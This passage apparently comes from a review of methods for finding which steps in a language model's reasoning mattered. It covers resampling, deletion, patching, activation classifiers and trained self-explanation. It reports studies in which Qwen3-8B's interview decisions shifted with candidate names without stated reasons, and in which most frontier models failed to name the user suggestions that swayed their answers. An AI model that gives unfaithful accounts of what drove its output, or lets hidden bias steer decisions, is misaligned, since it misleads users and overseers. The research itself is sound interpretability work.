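If the outcome distribution stays the same over a stretch of text, a researcher can combine the rollouts from all the positions in it. Ten neighbouring positions with 20 rollouts each provide 200 rollouts, which reduces the standard error of a 50% share from 11.2 to 3.5 percentage points. But combining rollouts across a sudden change would blur it, so the researcher has to find the changes first.

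In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues do this in three stages. A changepoint algorithm divides the response wherever the answers seem to shift abruptly. Within each segment, the method averages the answer counts from nearby positions, giving closer ones more weight. Finally, it tunes its settings, including the amount of smoothing, by checking how well different values predict held-out rollouts.

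Testing the method took 1.77 billion tokens of generated reference data on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 rollouts for each likely next token at every position. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was resampled at every token, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence. The noise was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, as the formula predicts.

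The table shows how many times more rollouts the unsmoothed data would need to be as accurate as the smoothed data.

| Rollouts per position | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Smoothing mainly helps by letting researchers draw fewer rollouts. It adds almost no accuracy at 100 rollouts per sentence, the number Bogdan and colleagues used, but with smoothing, 30 rollouts per sentence are about as accurate as 93 without it. Using 30 would reduce the number of tokens generated to analyze the average response from 30 million to about 9 million. This estimate assumes that the gain carries over to long mathematical reasoning, but the test used much shorter responses, with rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens.

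The method is weakest at the largest forks, which researchers often most want to find. Bigelow and colleagues measured the size of a fork as the share of probability that moves between answers from one position to the next. Smoothing improved accuracy around forks of at least 10 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared at 15 points, and at 20 points smoothing was slightly less accurate than the raw data. Skipping positions also hides forks. With 30 rollouts per position, the error near forks more than doubled when the researchers sampled every 16 tokens instead of every four.

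The smoothed curves are also unsuitable for significance tests. The method's 90% intervals contained the observed values only 48–64% of the time, so Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the estimates without the intervals. Smoothing doesn't directly improve estimates of counterfactual importance, because combining answers from neighbouring positions doesn't produce more replacements for a particular sentence.

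### What access each method needs

Resampling and forced answering require only the ability to give a model part of a response and have it continue. The token-by-token version of resampling also requires the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which are used to decide which alternatives to try and how to weight them.

Scoring a text after deleting a sentence requires the log-probability of every remaining token, including those the researcher supplied. Some services report log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates, which isn't enough. Measuring the change with KL divergence requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position. Wei and colleagues call their deletion method "black-box", meaning it works without access to the model's internals, but their overview of methods classes log-probabilities as white-box access.

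Activation patching, ablation and attention suppression require the model's weights or a service that lets researchers read and overwrite activations. Attribution patching also needs gradients, and a backward pass takes more memory than a forward pass because it requires storing activations from every layer.

Some companies hide their models' raw reasoning or don't let users continue from an edited version of it. Outside researchers can still change the prompt and rerun these models from the beginning, but only the developer can resample a sentence of the reasoning.

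## What can a person learn from each kind of result?

Resampling can show which sentences changed the answer a model was likely to give. Deleting or masking text shows which earlier passages made later ones likely, and patching shows where a model holds particular information on the prompts tested. None of these results fully explains an answer, but they are useful because reading the reasoning is a poor way to find out which steps mattered.

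### What each result leaves unexplained

Resampling can show that writing a particular sentence raised the chance of a particular answer. That tells a person where a response went right or wrong, but not why the model wrote the sentence or how it got from there to the answer. It also misses whatever the model was going to do anyway. Du and colleagues found that 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to be correct from the first step onwards with reasoning mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They infer that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to respond. But these probabilities come from rollouts that include all the later reasoning, so the model may just have become more reliable at working the problems out. Forcing an answer before the first step would help distinguish the two explanations.

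Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. They asked the model whether the poster was in the wrong in each of 100 online posts about personal conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained at least one step with a substantial effect on the answer. When the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the poster was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. The hint may have made the reasoning irrelevant, or it may have made the model write similarly biased reasoning every time. Either way, no single step would change the expected answer much.

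Deleting or masking text can give evidence that one passage was needed to predict another, which helps a person trace a claim to its source. But when two passages contain the same information, each can look unnecessary, as with the two emails about a meeting. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that removing a single step from mathematical reasoning often had no measurable effect, so they removed steps in groups. Deleting or masking text also doesn't show whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route.

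Patching supports statements such as "this head carries this information on these prompts", though the head may do other things on other prompts. Patching something larger than a head supports only a less specific statement. In the lookup task with made-up names, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the whole residual stream at the tokens where the model wrote a name. This showed that the model used the information at those tokens, but not which heads put it there or read it. They also note that patches in the earliest layers are close to swapping the word itself, so they reveal little more than a text edit would.

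### Readable units and the model's own

People study sentences because they can read them, and attention heads because the architecture separates them, but these may not match the units in which the model computes.

An influence can build up over a passage. Du and colleagues found that when Qwen3-1.7B reasoned its way to a wrong answer, that answer's probability climbed gradually in 59% of cases. A single step accounted for at least half of the climb in only 24% of cases. Their method also leaves out about a quarter of the large jumps it detects, because it can't assign them to one step. A list of important sentences can therefore miss gradual influences, such as the hints that slowly biased the reasoning in the transplant experiments.

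Information inside the model can be just as spread out. Nikankin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a step's importance from activations, and no single layer or token position worked as well as all of them together. They tried and failed to interpret what the classifier had learned, so a result can predict something accurately without giving a person an explanation they can understand.

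### What sways a hiring decision

The résumé study by Macar and colleagues shows what resampling can add when a model never states the reason for a bias. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé came in four versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. The researchers picked eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, with an average "yes" rate of 46%.

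They resampled once from every sentence in 500 chains of thought per version and averaged the effects of similar sentences. To group the sentences, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, then sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters by meaning.

For all eight résumés, one of the most favourable remarks was that the decision was only whether to interview the candidate. This remark raised the chance of a "yes" by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to interview someone sets a lower standard than deciding whether to hire them. For one résumé, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of a "yes" by 5.9 points.

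The detailed results give mixed support for the earlier finding that calling a candidate overqualified makes an interview less likely. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of a "yes" by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. The model may already have noted the candidate's seniority before writing the second remark, so the chance of a "yes" may already have fallen. Effects this small could also be noise.

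Resampling can distinguish a sentence's effect on the answer from its correlation with the answer. Responses containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

To study bias, Macar and colleagues compared the versions with names suggesting a Black woman and a White man. Remarks that favoured an interview tended to be more common for the Black woman, matching the direction of the bias earlier research had found in the decisions. The correlation between a cluster's effect and the difference in its frequency between the two versions was 0.25 (p = 0.004), so the effects account for only about 6% of the variation in those differences. A correlation of 0.25 gives that p-value with about 128 clusters, or 16 per résumé, so the analysis may have used only half of the clusters.

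Macar and colleagues also estimate that the sentences account for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. This figure comes from a regression, not resampling. For each résumé, the regression predicts the decision from the name and from whether sentences from each of 16 clusters appear, so it relies on the kind of correlation that makes "Therefore, the answer is no" look decisive. The result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The percentage is also unstable when the total effect is small, and with 500 responses per name, the difference in interview rates has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

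The resampling results are more trustworthy and give an employer something specific to examine, such as why language skills count against a candidate. They don't explain how a name makes some remarks more likely than others.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

If people could recognise the important steps by reading, they would have less need to resample. Du and colleagues tested whether people can do this on mathematics problems. They measured each step's effect with 50 rollouts and a changepoint test, which pools the rollouts on either side of a sudden change. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. When they split the rollouts in half and picked steps using one half, 97–99% of those steps also passed the test on the other half.

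In the geometry problem described earlier, one self-check was "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and the other was "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Only the second affected the probability of the final answer. Nothing in its wording shows that it nearly settles the answer, though a careful reader might suspect that it matters more because it is more specific.

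Du and colleagues then asked four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge each step's effect from the text. Each model received the question, the correct answer and the full response. The researchers also trained versions of these models, called critics, on the rollout results. Most tests used responses that Qwen3-1.7B generated with its reasoning mode off. Only about 2% of the steps in those responses were consequential.

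Each ranking of the steps gets a score equal to its average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one. The rollout results are noisy, so even a perfect judge would score below 1. Using half of the rollouts to predict the labels computed from the other half gave a score of about 0.6, which is an estimate of the highest score a judge could get.

The best judge scored 0.065 on held-out problems from the training sources and 0.080 on a separate competition set. The table shows the trained critics' results on the held-out problems, split by whether the response ended in a correct answer. The ceiling for correct responses in the second column covers both sets.

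| Response | Critics' average precision | Ceiling | Share of the critics' top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–16% | 72% |

The critics were useful for finding where a response went wrong, at least for the few steps they ranked highest. Du and colleagues caution that this may be partly because incorrect responses often go wrong where they state the final answer, and that place is easy to spot. The critics were much worse at finding what made a correct response succeed.

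A step's effect depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the response doesn't show. The poor results are therefore unsurprising, but they don't prove that the text lacks the necessary information. The critics learned from only about 1,200 responses, so more training might help. Larger critics did little better than small ones, so size alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

Judges can also miss gaps in reasoning. In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers removed steps from the middle of chains of thought, and all three judges, including GPT-4.1, rated the incomplete reasoning too highly.

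### Predicting importance from activations

Nikankin and colleagues report much better results from activations, but they define importance differently. They count a step as important if the model needs it. They took correct responses to mathematics problems and deleted steps as long as the model, when forced to answer immediately, was still right in at least four of five tries and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable under the model.

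They then trained a small classifier to distinguish important steps from removable ones, using the model's activations at each step. The classifier was right 80–84% of the time across five models and two sets of problems, where guessing would give 50%. Its input contained nothing from later steps, so it could often identify an important step before the model had written anything that relied on it. When the model processed a step without the earlier text, accuracy fell to 57–76%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the full reasoning, was right at most 60% of the time.

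The labels came partly from a gradient-based measure, so the classifier might only have learned to reproduce that measure. To check, Nikankin and colleagues made new labels by trying to delete steps in random order, and the classifier's accuracy was still 75–83%.

The researchers conclude that activations contain more information about importance than the text does. The comparison with Gemini doesn't establish this, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled steps and Gemini had only instructions. Classifiers also did equally well with activations from a different model that had read the same reasoning, so the information isn't specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that activations are fully determined by their input, so they can make information easier to extract but can't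 add any.

The classifier's success also doesn't show that the model uses this information. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of networks that solve puzzles, found that classifiers could predict many features of a puzzle from the activations. But a classifier's accuracy didn't show which activations mattered most to the solution.

An accuracy of 80% is less impressive when important steps are rare. Nikankin and colleagues tested equal numbers of important and removable steps and left out the cases in between. If only 2% of steps were important, as in the study by Du and colleagues, and a classifier were right 80% of the time about both kinds, about 8% of the steps it flagged as important would be important.

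The two definitions can rank the same steps in opposite order. Suppose a model notices a sign error, corrects a coordinate and then calculates a length. Noticing the error may greatly raise the chance of a correct answer, but once the corrected coordinate is in the text, a researcher can delete the remark about the error without lowering that chance. Deleting the calculation may lower it, yet resampling the calculation may have no effect because the model would always do it again.

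Other studies test a step's importance in different ways. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly changes the numbers in a step and measures the effect on the answer the model gives when forced to answer at that point. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) instead alters the model's parameters and measures the change in its confidence. A person who reads that a step is important therefore needs to know which test the study used.

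### Asking the model what changed its answer

A model could also generate its own explanation of what influenced its output. Training it to do so is difficult because researchers can't write a fixed set of correct explanations in advance. As *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out, the right explanation depends on how that particular model behaves when its input changes.

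Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, generate the right explanations by running the model with and without a piece of information, such as a user's suggested answer. If the model gives the suggested answer, they remove the suggestion and ask four more times. They count the suggestion as influential if the same answer appears at most once and as not influential if it appears at least three times, and they leave out cases where it appears twice. This test measures the importance of information in the prompt, not of a step in the reasoning.

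Eleven frontier models were asked to end each answer with a line naming the information it relied on. Nine of the models named only 1–31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that made no difference. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where chance is 0.50.

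Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own responses, replacing only the last line with the correct statement. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Qwen3-8B stayed at chance when the correct statements were shuffled between examples, so the original training had taught it more than the format. Training the same model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning raised the score for its reasoning to 0.74, but its final statements stayed at chance.

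These scores make the task look easier than it is. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76–0.89, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The statements are most useful when the answer matches the suggestion, because the user can't tell whether the model would have given the same answer without it. In those cases, three of the trained models scored 0.69–0.82, up from 0.49–0.68.

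The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of information. Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its score on search tool results from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information improved scores on all four and on some kinds left out of training, but hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models observe their own calculations. A model might instead learn that suggestions tend to matter on questions that are hard for it. Their test also doesn't detect information that only reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway, so a model that reports relying on nothing may still have used the suggestion.

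Some self-explanations are easier to check because a researcher can test them directly. For example, a model can generate a change to the input that would supposedly flip its own prediction, and a researcher can run the changed input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the changes generated by larger models flipped the prediction more often. Similarly, a researcher can check a statement about which information a model relied on by running the model again without that information. Zhou and colleagues recommend this check when the stakes are high.
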